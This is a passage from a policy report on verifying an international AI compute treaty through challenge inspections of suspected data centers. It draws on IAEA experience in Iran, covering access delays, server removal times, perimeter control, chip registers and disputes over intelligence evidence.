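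David Albright, a physicist who heads a Washington research institute that tracks nuclear programs, was among those who warned that 24 days could be enough to move smaller activities and clean up after them. His argument is strongest for work that uses little or no uranium. Explosive tests, computer modelling and the manufacture of centrifuge parts all matter to a weapons program, and a site used for any of them might be emptied within days.

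Critics could also point out that the clock started only after an exchange of questions with no time limit, and that on day 24 Iran would be obliged to comply but would still control access to the site. INSS, an Israeli security studies institute, emphasized that only the IAEA could start the clock, so even a government that was sure of its intelligence could not do so.

Later events partly supported both sides. Uranium particles survived at the three sites that inspectors sampled in 2019 and 2020, as Moniz would have expected. But inspectors waited at least 212 days to enter two of them. Although the 24-day procedure was still formally in effect, the agency took the dispute to its own board instead. A time limit in a treaty does little if nobody invokes it, or if the members who would have to enforce it are no longer cooperating.

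For data centers, the critics' technical argument is the more relevant one, since Moniz's confidence depended on the chemistry of uranium.

### How long it would take to empty the example site

The example site's 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. NVIDIA's own model, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kg, so 1,250 of them would weigh roughly 163 tonnes. The host could leave the cables, cooling equipment and substation behind, because the violation is having the chips.

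The main constraint is the time it takes to get the servers out of their racks and to the loading dock, not their weight. A heavy truck could carry 100 of these servers, about 13 tonnes, so 13 loads would be enough. The two cases below rest on assumptions about labor that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

In the fast case, the host has rehearsed. It has trucks nearby and 40 pairs of workers with lifting equipment, who work around the clock. They cut the cables instead of labelling them, and each pair takes 30 minutes to bring one server to the dock:

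1,250 servers × 0.5 hours ÷ 40 pairs ≈ 15.6 hours

An hour to shut the hall down and another hour or so for the last truck bring the total to about 18 hours.

In the slow case, the host trusts only a few people with the secret and wants to use the machines again. It has eight teams of three, who work 16 hours a day, spend 90 minutes on each server and pack 50 to a truck, for 25 loads in all:

1,250 servers × 1.5 hours ÷ 8 teams ≈ 234 hours, or 14.6 working days

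Half a day at each end for shutdown and the final loads makes it about 16 days.

A real move suggests that the fast case is ambitious but plausible. At the end of 2022, Elon Musk had a Twitter data center in Sacramento emptied without waiting for the usual planning. His improvised crew moved more than 700 racks in three days, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*. The previous record there was 30 racks in a month. With four servers to a rack, the example site would have 313 racks, which would take about 32 hours to clear at the crew's pace and more than ten months at the old record pace. The comparison is rough because the Twitter racks held ordinary servers, but Musk's crew was faster mostly because it took less care.

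The JCPOA's 24 days would give the host enough time to remove all the servers, even in the slow case. The five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be enough in the fast case or at Musk's pace, but the slow crew would have moved only about 380 servers. With 24 hours, the rehearsed crew would finish with six hours to spare, but half as many workers would need about 33 hours, so inspectors would find servers still in their racks. With two hours' notice, even the fast crew would have removed only about 80 servers.

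These figures assume that the host learns of the inspection when the clock starts. A leak from the council or a preliminary diplomatic question would give it extra days. The host could also reduce the work by removing only the boards that hold the chips, or by using newer chips, since it would need to move half as many if each were twice as fast.

However, moving the servers stops whatever they were running. To restart, the host needs another hall with 10 MW of power and cooling, and few governments keep one empty. Without one, the chips sit in a warehouse, hidden from inspectors but unable to train anything. An inspection that finds an empty hall may therefore still have interrupted a training run for weeks or months.

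### Computation continues during the wait

The host might prefer to leave the chips running during a delay. Delay at Iran's disputed sites mostly affected evidence of past work, so the suspected activity did not advance while diplomats argued. (A hidden enrichment plant would have been different, because its centrifuges would have kept producing enriched uranium.) At the example site, each day of delay would add about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP to a training run, at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier.

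| Clock | Maximum wait or minimum notice | Servers gone, fast case | Servers gone, slow case | FLOP if the hall keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, on a site already under inspection | 2 hours | About 80 | None | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Additional Protocol, elsewhere | 24 hours | All 1,250 | About 40 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 24 hours | All 1,250, if nobody checks the exits | About 40 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
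| Chemical Weapons Convention | 120 hours | All 1,250 | About 380 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| JCPOA | 24 days | All 1,250 | All 1,250 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |

The last column and the two before it are alternatives, because a server cannot train a model while it is being moved. Over 24 days, however, the host could train for part of the time and still empty the hall. With a rehearsed crew, the host could run the hall for 23 days, performing 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and empty it on the last day. The slow crew would have to start after eight days, by which time the hall would have performed 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either total exceeds the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

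A 24-hour wait allows only about a third of that ceiling, but it is long enough to exceed a second limit. Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, because the weights of many large models (the numbers that training produces) are already public, and a modest amount of extra training could make such a model more capable. The example site reaches 10²³ FLOP in about seven hours, so someone there could start a banned post-training run when the request arrived and finish it before inspectors entered.

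A training run would usually have started before inspectors requested access. If the hall had already been training for two days, another 24 hours would take it past the main ceiling. If it had been training for a month, it would have broken the rule long before, and the extra day would make little difference. A short deadline for access matters most when suspicion arises early, which depends more on intelligence than on the treaty's timetable.

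The sites also differ in what they produce. Enriched uranium is a physical stock, so if Iran moved a kilogram to another building, the first had a kilogram less, and inspectors who found the material could measure and seal it. But the host of a data center can copy a finished model and keep the original.

An operator can copy the model quickly. Suppose the model has 700 billion weights, about as many as DeepSeek-R1, and stores each in one byte. The 700-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive and crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second network link in under ten minutes. The operator could also move an unfinished training run to another hall and continue it there. The saved state needed to resume training is perhaps ten times larger than the model file, so the same link would carry it in under two hours. If inspectors later seized every chip at the example site, they would stop training there but would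 not recover the model.

### Watching the exits

If negotiators cannot make the wait much shorter than a day, they can try to stop the host from removing things from the site during it. Perimeter control means watching the site's exits and checking what leaves between the demand for access and the inspectors' entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft AI treaty both provide for it.

Under the convention, the host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video, or let members of the inspection team do the recording. The team takes over when it reaches the perimeter. Inspectors can photograph and film the exits, walk the rest of the boundary under escort, and inspect departing vehicles, though the host can limit what they see inside the vehicles to protect unrelated secrets. If it does, it must make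 "every reasonable effort" to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

At the example site, much of this would come too late. The host knows the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and need not record anything until 12 hours afterwards. That leaves 24 hours with no log, and the fast crew needs only 18. At Musk's pace, the last trucks would leave 24 to 32 hours after the host learns the location, when the only record might be the host's own. Inspectors can arrive at the perimeter as late as hour 48, by which time the building would be empty at either pace.

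The same rules would work well against a less prepared host. The slow crew would have moved about 130 servers by the time inspectors arrived at hour 48, and the other 1,120 would have to pass the inspectors' cameras to leave. The host would probably give up on moving servers and argue about access instead.

The convention also exempts people leaving the site, and their personal passenger vehicles, from inspection. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for tanks of chemicals, but an ordinary car could carry two H100 servers, so 625 trips would empty the hall. Over the 72 hours in which the sides may still be negotiating at the perimeter, that is about nine cars an hour, which might not stand out at a large base. Inspectors could not open the trunks, though they could log and photograph the cars and might notice if they sat low.

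The draft by Scher and colleagues fixes both weaknesses on paper. During the 24 hours before entry, officials from any party may inspect "any people or vehicles leaving", and other parties may keep the site under surveillance. The draft has no grace period and no exemption for private cars. It also requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips. If officials found even one truck of unregistered servers at the gate, they would therefore have evidence of a violation, even if the host had an innocent explanation.

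The draft does not say how those officials would get there. The right to check exits begins when the council calls for the inspection, but the officials may be in another country then, and 13 trucks could leave before they landed. The draft does place American and Chinese inspectors at declared facilities where larger approved training runs take place, and some of those inspectors might be within a few hours' drive. Parties could also station exit teams in each other's capitals. Without some such arrangement, trucks could leave in the first hours almost as freely as they can under the convention.

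Searching vehicles at a military base would raise separate objections, since the trucks may carry weapons or documents that no foreign official should see. The draft lacks an equivalent of the convention's detailed rules for partly inspecting a vehicle. It would need one, perhaps a check limited to whether the cargo includes racks or servers. Drawing the perimeter tightly around the hall would leave one or two doors to watch instead of every gate on the base, but the host could then move servers into the next building, outside the perimeter.

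Governments can reduce the gap by collecting satellite images before they request access, which helped at Parchin. A satellite that passes once or twice a day could easily miss 13 trucks at night, but it might show that a hall that had been giving off 10 MW of heat had suddenly gone cold. That would be a reason for suspicion and would show roughly when someone switched the servers off.

None of this would stop someone from sending a model out over the network. Sending the 700-gigabyte file over a full day would require only about 65 megabits per second, similar to a dozen high-definition video streams, and encryption would make it look like the rest of the base's traffic. The draft would limit network bandwidth at monitored data centers, but an undeclared hall would have no such limit. Negotiators could require a host to disconnect a suspected building as soon as it received the request.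 Inspectors would then have to take the host's word that the building had stayed disconnected until they arrived, and the host would have good reasons to refuse to disconnect the rest of a working base. Even perfect network monitoring would miss a portable drive in someone's pocket. The draft would allow officials to search for one, but the convention's rules would not allow them to search the person carrying it.

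## What inspectors could prove inside a suspected data center

Uranium work leaves particles that can outlast the building where it happened, so inspectors could still find some at Varamin sixteen years after Iran had demolished most of the site. Milling or machining uranium, or leaking uranium gas into the air, releases particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which settle in cracks, air ducts and soil. Scrubbing removes many of them but pushes others deeper.

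A uranium particle weighing a few trillionths of a gram contains around 10 billion uranium atoms. A laboratory can sort those atoms by mass and measure the share that is uranium-235, which is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium and higher after enrichment. Washing or burning the particle doesn't change that share. Uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms, so a delay of twenty years makes no measurable difference. Laboratories can also compare particles from different places, which helped the IAEA link much of the contamination at Kalaye Electric to imported parts.

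An AI chip's only physical by-product is heat, which is the same whether the chip is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. The useful evidence is in the equipment, the building and the records, and the host controls most of it.

An inspector at the example site might have to prove any of three claims:

- A data center is or was there.
- It held more chips than the agreement allows.
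- It ran a forbidden workload, such as a training run above the FLOP ceiling.

The evidence is weaker for claims further down the list. What the agreement bans determines which claim inspectors have to prove. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, proving the number of chips is enough. If an agreement restricted only training runs, inspectors would have to prove the workload.

The choice between a rule against undeclared chips and a rule against large training runs matters because AI chips have many lawful uses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership lists renting computing to cloud customers, choosing which advertisements and posts people see, and traditional supercomputing at American national laboratories, among others. A host caught with 10,000 undeclared chips could say that it was using them to simulate aircraft. That might be true, and if so it would be a defense under a rule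 against large training runs, but not under a rule against undeclared chips.

### If the servers are still in their racks

Inspectors who get inside a working hall can prove within minutes that it is a data center. They can prove a violation of the draft treaty without counting all 10,000 chips, because three working H100 servers would exceed its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A full count would still help them estimate how much training the hall could have done.

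The agreement would have to specify how to calculate H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's chip ownership data compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the figures for the example site use 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that matches the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but gains no speed from the 8-bit format would count as one H100-equivalent by the 16-bit measure and half of one by the 8-bit measure. Thirty such chips would be over the draft's limit by the first measure and under it by the second, and a host could exploit an unclear definition.

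Serial numbers can connect a chip to its seller and first buyer. If the register placed a chip found at the example site in a declared data center, inspectors would know that someone had moved it without permission. If the register did not list the chip, the likely explanations would be smuggling or unreported production. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. They add that a rough idea of what should be there can also help, since a building too small for the chips its owner claims to keep there is suspicious.

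False labels and replica servers could mislead inspectors. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over an alleged scheme to send restricted servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China. To hide this, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to be storing the real servers. Some of the replicas were on display for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The department also says a surveillance camera filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto replicas and boxes before a later Commerce Department inspection. The defendants are presumed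 innocent.

Replicas would help the host at the declared data center that the chips came from, where they would make the missing chips seem to be there, but not at the example site, where the host wants inspectors to see fewer servers. The result of inspecting the suspected hall may therefore depend on how carefully someone checked the declared data center months earlier.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works and, where the extra time is worth it, asking a powered-on chip to identify itself cryptographically. In this test, called attestation, the inspector's device sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A sticker cannot produce a signature, and a recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong number. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024),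 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments. Anyone who extracted a key could use it to make another device pass as the missing chip.

Power readings give a rougher count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership uses disclosures by CoreWeave, a cloud company, to work out how much capacity each chip needs once servers, networking and other computing equipment are included. The answer is about 1,472 watts for an H100, more than twice what the chip alone draws. For the newer B200 it estimates 2,080 watts. If inspectors measured 8.5 MW going to the computing equipment at the example site, they could calculate:

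8.5 MW ÷ 1,472 W ≈ 5,800 H100s

8.5 MW ÷ 2,080 W ≈ 4,100 B200s ≈ 10,200 H100-equivalents

The second line counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's figures for a large site in Texas. The same power reading could therefore mean nearly twice as much computing capacity, depending on the chips. The example site's 10 MW fits a hall of newer chips better than one full of H100s, which would need nearly 15 MW for the computing equipment alone. A host could also turn off half the servers before inspectors read the meter.

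### Proving what the chips computed

Even in a data hall full of working chips, inspectors would struggle to prove what the chips had been doing. They could measure power use and network traffic while a job was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that software trained on such measurements has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests involved cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tried the method on an operator who disguises the work. Inspectors also could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone. An error rate of one in twenty would be high for a method used to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

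Stopping the training run is easier for the host than disguising it. With a day's warning, the host can save the run elsewhere, delete the local copy and have a real weather simulation running for inspectors to measure when they arrive.

Inspectors could ask for records of earlier work. Cloud companies keep billing data that show how many chips each customer used and for how long, but a military data center would have no such data because it has no customers to bill. The software that assigns jobs to servers normally keeps logs, but someone could delete or rewrite them. H100 chips also contain counters that track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the weakest proposed basis for on-chip metering against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them.

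The trained model itself would be the most useful evidence, though even that might not settle the question. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, a fragment of text on which the model trains. A model with 70 billion weights would therefore reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP at about 2.4 trillion tokens. Inspectors could work out the number of weights from the size of the file, but not the number of tokens. The host might also claim to have downloaded the model, since many models are public.

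Another approach, compute accounting, asks the host to show that its chips were busy with permitted work. Inspectors add up the hours that all the chips could have worked and subtract the hours they can verify. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the host has made its case. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours on H100s. Over a hundred days, 10,000 of them have 24 million chip-hours available:

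702,000 ÷ 24,000,000 ≈ 2.9 percent

The host would have to account for more than 97 percent of the hall's time to rule out a single forbidden run, and for 99.7 percent to rule out a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the declared work by rerunning parts of it in a data center both sides trust. The host would have to hand over its code and data for this, and no such data center exists yet.

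Baker and colleagues propose devices to intercept the data passing between chips and sensors to record power use, so that inspectors could compare both with the host's declarations. Like monitoring software in the chips, these would work only at declared data centers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their schemes depend on the host's active participation. Challenge inspections are for hosts that are not participating, so if a treaty required inspectors to prove what a data center was computing, they would need the evidence they are least likely to get.

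### If the hall is empty

An emptied hall would still have its substation and cooling plant, which are difficult to remove within days and would normally last for decades. The cooling equipment is especially informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, and inspectors can look inside for racks, pipes and cable trays that would explain it.

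This would be strong evidence that the building had been a data center, but weak evidence of which kind. Ordinary servers also need power and cooling, as does cryptocurrency mining, in which specialized computers perform calculations to earn digital money. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures for 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The size of the substation sets an upper limit on how many chips the hall could have run, but no lower limit. Old electricity bills would show whether the hall had used the power day and night, but not what it had used the power for.

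Leftover cables could help inspectors narrow down what a building had housed. AI servers usually have one fast network connection for each chip, so a crew that cut the cables to remove the servers faster might leave about 10,000 cut ends behind. Inspectors could count them, and so many would be difficult to explain as an office network. But supercomputers that simulate weather or weapons also need fast connections between machines, and a crew with an extra day could remove the cables too.

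The floor would provide only limited evidence. A rack of four H100 servers puts more than half a tonne on less than a square meter, so an upper floor might need strengthening, but a workshop or an archive might need it too. A concrete slab at ground level could carry the racks without alteration. Bolt holes and marks could show where racks had been, until someone laid a new surface.

Purchase records may be the best evidence of how many chips an emptied hall once held, because some copies are outside the host's control. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors. A supplier could still have its invoice for 1,250 servers after the host had cleaned out the building. But the invoice proves only the sale, since an intermediary may have bought the servers, given a false destination and passed them on. Avellar and Grunewald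 think document checks work mainly against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, and most governments would be more sophisticated than that.

| Evidence | A data center is or was here | It held too many chips | It ran a forbidden workload | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in their racks | Conclusive | Conclusive, if inspectors test that they work | None | Until the host moves them |
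| Serial numbers and attestation | Conclusive | Strong, and may identify the buyer | None | As long as the chips remain; attestation needs power |
| Live power and network readings | Strong | Rough, within about a factor of two | Weak | Only while the machines run |
| Logs and chip counters | Strong | Moderate | Strong if genuine | Until someone deletes or resets them |
| Substation and cooling plant | Strong | Upper limit only | None | Years or decades |
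| Cabling | Strong | Moderate, if the ends remain | Very weak | Until the host has a spare day |
| Floor | Weak | None | None | Until someone resurfaces it |
| Purchase records | Moderate | Strong for a sale, weaker for delivery to this hall | None | Years, if suppliers keep copies |

Inspectors at an empty hall could therefore prove that someone had built and used a data center there without being able to prove a violation. The IAEA was in a similar position at Parchin, where it could dispute Iran's account of the building but could not find the cylinder.

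### Counting chips instead of searching for them

Most of the IAEA's routine work is closer to bookkeeping than to detective work. Its inspectors compare the nuclear material that a plant should have with the amount they measure, and ask about any difference. For chips, the calculation would be:

missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips counted

Suppose a declared data center began the year with 50,000 chips, received 20,000, sent 5,000 to another registered site and scrapped 250. It should have 64,750. If inspectors count 54,750, the owner has to explain where the other 10,000 went. Emptying the suspected site overnight would not help, because the chips would still be missing from the declared site where the register lists them. The host could correct the count only by bringing them back, past any cameras at that site's doors.

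Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them, and a careful count should match the register. At a plant that handles tonnes of uranium as powder or liquid, the measured amount never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks inside the pipes.

Chip failures complicate this accounting. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a world stock of 20 million chips would produce about 90,000 discards a year, nine times as many as the example site needs. A host could write off working chips as broken and send them to a secret hall. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or watch someone destroy them, before removing them from the register.

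Inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If replicas had replaced 10,000 chips at a site with a million, testing 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replica. If the owner had taken the same 10,000 from sites all over the world, inspectors would need to test about 6,000 for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would show that the chips were probably still in the country. The inspectors would have to choose the chips, because an owner who chose them would send real ones.

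The register would ideally start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from there through testing, packaging and installation. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to relying on searches for secret data centers, because a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance. Tracking would also help if a host split its chips among many small, inconspicuous buildings, because the count would show that chips were missing without inspectors having to find each building.

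Governments are far from having such a register. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export filings show what companies have shipped in total but not what each site holds now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Most existing chips went on sale before anyone tried to track them all.

The best public substitute is a tally by Epoch AI. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, the world had about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. The example site would need 1 percent of that million.

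The 78 percent is less reassuring than it sounds because it rests on estimates. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from chipmakers' revenue, then divided them among owners with the help of company statements and analysts' estimates. It did not count chips or read serial numbers. Its figures show who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. A separate Epoch AI project had identified the facilities that house only about 15 percent of the total. Some chips in the tally were sold to server assemblers and could take weeks or months to reach a data center.

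Smuggling adds another gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of NVIDIA chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export rules. It counts these separately from official Chinese purchases and does not know how far the two groups of buyers overlap. It assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the largest cloud companies. That is probably right for most of them, but it would have to be verified before a treaty could rely on it.

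The tally might still help an investigator decide whom to question. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from NVIDIA. If that were true, the missing chips would be enough to fill the example site at least once. A register is meant to reveal such a gap, though the gap alone would not show where the chips had gone.

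### How the IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges

A register is only as reliable as the monitoring during its least-watched period. The IAEA uses seals, cameras and counts to keep an unbroken record of where controlled items are, which it calls continuity of knowledge. The agency lost this continuity for Iran's centrifuge production after 2021.

Under the JCPOA, the agency monitored the workshops where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts, to check how many centrifuges Iran could build. In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing the recordings, though it let the cameras run. That June, an attack on a workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and damaged another. Iran removed all four, and the agency took about six months to get Iran's agreement to replace them. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras at its nuclear sites and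 workshops.

The IAEA later reported that it had lost, and would not be able to restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants in those years under the basic safeguards agreement and could count the centrifuges installed there, but they could not tell how many more Iran had made and stored. The agency could no longer rule out a hidden stock, although the gap in its knowledge did not prove that one existed.

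Centrifuges are the closest thing in Iran's program to AI chips. Both are manufactured objects that a truck can carry. A centrifuge that has never contained uranium leaves no particles for an inspector to find, so environmental sampling cannot correct a wrong count of centrifuges until someone uses them.

A gap in camera monitoring is more serious at a chip factory than at a warehouse. If cameras fail for a month at a warehouse full of registered chips, inspectors can later test the chips against the register and find out which are missing. At a factory, nobody outside would know how many chips were made that month, so inspectors would have no correct total to check against. Iran's gap affected centrifuge production, so every later count of its centrifuges had to start from a figure that Iran supplied or the agency estimated.

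An AI agreement would begin with a similar gap, because chips would have been produced for several years before any register existed. Sellers' records could fill part of the gap for chips sold across borders, but Iran made its own centrifuges, and China increasingly makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI attributes all of the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei to Chinese customers as a group, without saying which ones. If inspectors could not monitor a Chinese chip factory for six months, they would have no foreign company's invoices to show how many chips the factory had produced.

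## Requests based on intelligence: what supports them and how they are contested

A gap in a chip register can show that chips are missing, but a government that wants an inspection has to name a building. In Iran, several of the sites were identified by other governments' intelligence. The IAEA then had to give Iran enough reasons to justify a visit, while the governments that supplied the intelligence wanted to protect their sources and Iran asked to see the documents. We will call this conflict the disclosure problem.

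The conflict between supporting a request with evidence and protecting the source is hard to resolve through negotiation, because the details that make a tip convincing are often the ones that expose who provided it. A memo with its distribution list intact is easier to authenticate than a typed summary, but it also gives the accused government a list of people to question.

### The documents of 2005

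In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about documents that seemed to come from Iran's military. The agency did not name the state, but Iran and the journalist Gareth Porter both identify it as the United States. Porter says its sources remain unknown. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They covered a "green salt" project to supply uranium for secret enrichment, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's payload chamber to hold a new spherical payload.

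The agency showed Iran some of this material between February and May 2008 and asked for an explanation. In a 117-page reply, Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organizations but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents, mostly citing flaws in their form and format. Iran also argued that anyone could have altered or invented the files, since they were electronic.

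Iran had a better argument about what it was allowed to examine. In 2007 the agency agreed to give Iran access to the documents. In its *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA complains that Iran never received an original and saw only the material the agency showed it. The mission asks how a country can be expected to prove its innocence on that basis. It also cites a 1995 board discussion in which some states wanted to exclude intelligence data from safeguards altogether.

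Originals matter because a laboratory can test paper and ink, and a file's metadata may show who created it and when. Without the originals, Iran could dispute only what the documents said and how they looked. But no other party could compare the contents with Iran's own records.

Forgery was a reasonable worry. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that papers about uranium from Niger, which the Bush administration had used to help justify invading Iraq, were fabrications. The agency had compared their "form, format, contents and signature" with other correspondence. Porter argued in Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) that the agency was far less strict with the Iran documents, which lacked security markings and seals. The missing markings justified more questions, but they are weak evidence of forgery because a supplier might remove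 markings to protect its source, and a careful forger would probably add them.

### How the agency checked them

The agency asked the member state where the documents came from and what forensic tests it had done on them. It then looked for information that did not depend on the documents. More than ten member states supplied material, including purchase and financial records, details of foreign travel, and documents on how to manufacture certain explosive parts. The agency also used satellite images, published research and interviews, including one in 2007 with a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran with centrifuges.

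To work out what the missile was meant to carry, the agency brought in experts from countries that had not supplied the information. They ruled out chemical weapons and the other alternatives to a nuclear payload. Iran agreed in May 2008 that the information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons program, but denied that the information was true.

The agency's inquiry into a foreign expert shows how corroboration can work without exposing the first source. The agency had strong indications that he had helped Iran with explosives, and a member state said he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. The agency established by three separate routes, including the man himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. One of his publications also helped the agency confirm some features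 of the steel cylinder at Parchin. These findings did not prove that he had worked on a weapon, but they confirmed parts of the story that Iran could not dismiss by attacking the documents.

The IAEA judged its information "overall, credible" and repeated that judgment in its final assessment (IAEA, 2015). It also considered forgery unlikely because the material was so extensive and complex. Volume seems the weaker of these two reasons, since an intelligence service with enough time could produce a thousand consistent pages. The number of countries that supplied information is also less reassuring than it seems, because several governments may have passed on reports from the same agent. The agency called its sources independent, but outsiders cannot check that without seeing them.

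Iran also found a real gap in the case. According to its note, the agency acknowledged in writing in May 2008 that it had not given Iran any document connecting the green salt project to the explosives and missile work. The agency said in 2011 that it had since seen documents connecting the uranium and missile projects. This pattern fits both a real program that came to light gradually and a forger who filled the gaps as critics pointed them out. The purchase records and interviews therefore matter more than the documents' consistency with each other.

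### Parchin: reasons without documents

A tip can also be true but too vague to show inspectors where to look. In the early 2000s a member state alleged that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin. The agency used satellite images to choose which areas of the complex to visit, but its two visits in 2005 did not include the place where it later located the cylinder. Iran cited those visits to oppose the next request. It claimed in its 2012 note that the agency's deputy director general had said after the visits that the issue was concluded and would be "part of history".

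By November 2011 the agency could name the building it suspected. It published details of the cylinder, pointed to an earth bank that suggested explosive work, and had commercial satellite images consistent with this account. In May 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, still said that the agency had presented neither convincing reasons for a visit nor the document they were based on, Dawn reported. Radio Zamaneh's *Iran says no valid reason to give access to Parchin* mentions a letter of 2 May in which the agency pointed to satellite pictures of new activity at long-inactive buildings at Parchin.

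So Iran had received reasons, but not the documents. It also objected to the order of events. In its account, the two sides agreed in Vienna in mid-February that the agency would hand over documents on each topic and would not request access to Parchin until after the board's March meeting. The agency's team then requested access to Parchin on 20 and 21 February and turned down an offer of access on two other topics, detonators and the initiation of explosives. Iran says it also proposed a visit to Marivan, which the agency rejected. At the time the agency had only a rough location for the suspected experiment, so a visit might have repeated the mistake of 2005.

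The talks continued without the documents. *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, includes a September 2012 note that calls it illogical to make a claim without supporting it. Given the ongoing renovation at Parchin, Iran may well have been using the argument to gain time. But an innocent government would make the same demand, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China opening a military base on the evidence of documents it had not been allowed to keep.

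Handing over the documents would have risked exposing the source. At the example site, a host shown a photograph of server racks would learn that someone inside had a camera, and roughly when and where that person had stood. A host that sees the whole file also learns what the inspectors do not know, and therefore which evidence it most needs to remove.

### The archive Israel took in 2018

In 2018, Israel instead took the original documents and announced that it had them. On the night of 31 January, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and removed 55,000 pages and 183 discs holding roughly another 55,000 files, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington policy institute that was critical of the JCPOA, and its account relies partly on Israeli officials. The paper also reports that American and British intelligence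 officials considered the files genuine. Israel estimated that it had taken between 20 and 50 percent of the archive.

The files described the Amad Plan, the same program described in the 2005 documents, so anyone who still believed the documents were forged had to explain both collections. FDD cites Harvard researchers who concluded that the program had been more advanced than the agency judged in 2015. The archive also pointed to sites the agency had not known about, including a tunnel complex at Parchin.

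In September 2018, Israel's then prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, and urged the IAEA to inspect it, SpaceWar reported. Director General Yukiya Amano replied within days that the agency uses information from third parties but "does not take any information at face value" and does not discuss it publicly (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). FDD criticized the agency for being slow and secretive about the Israeli material.

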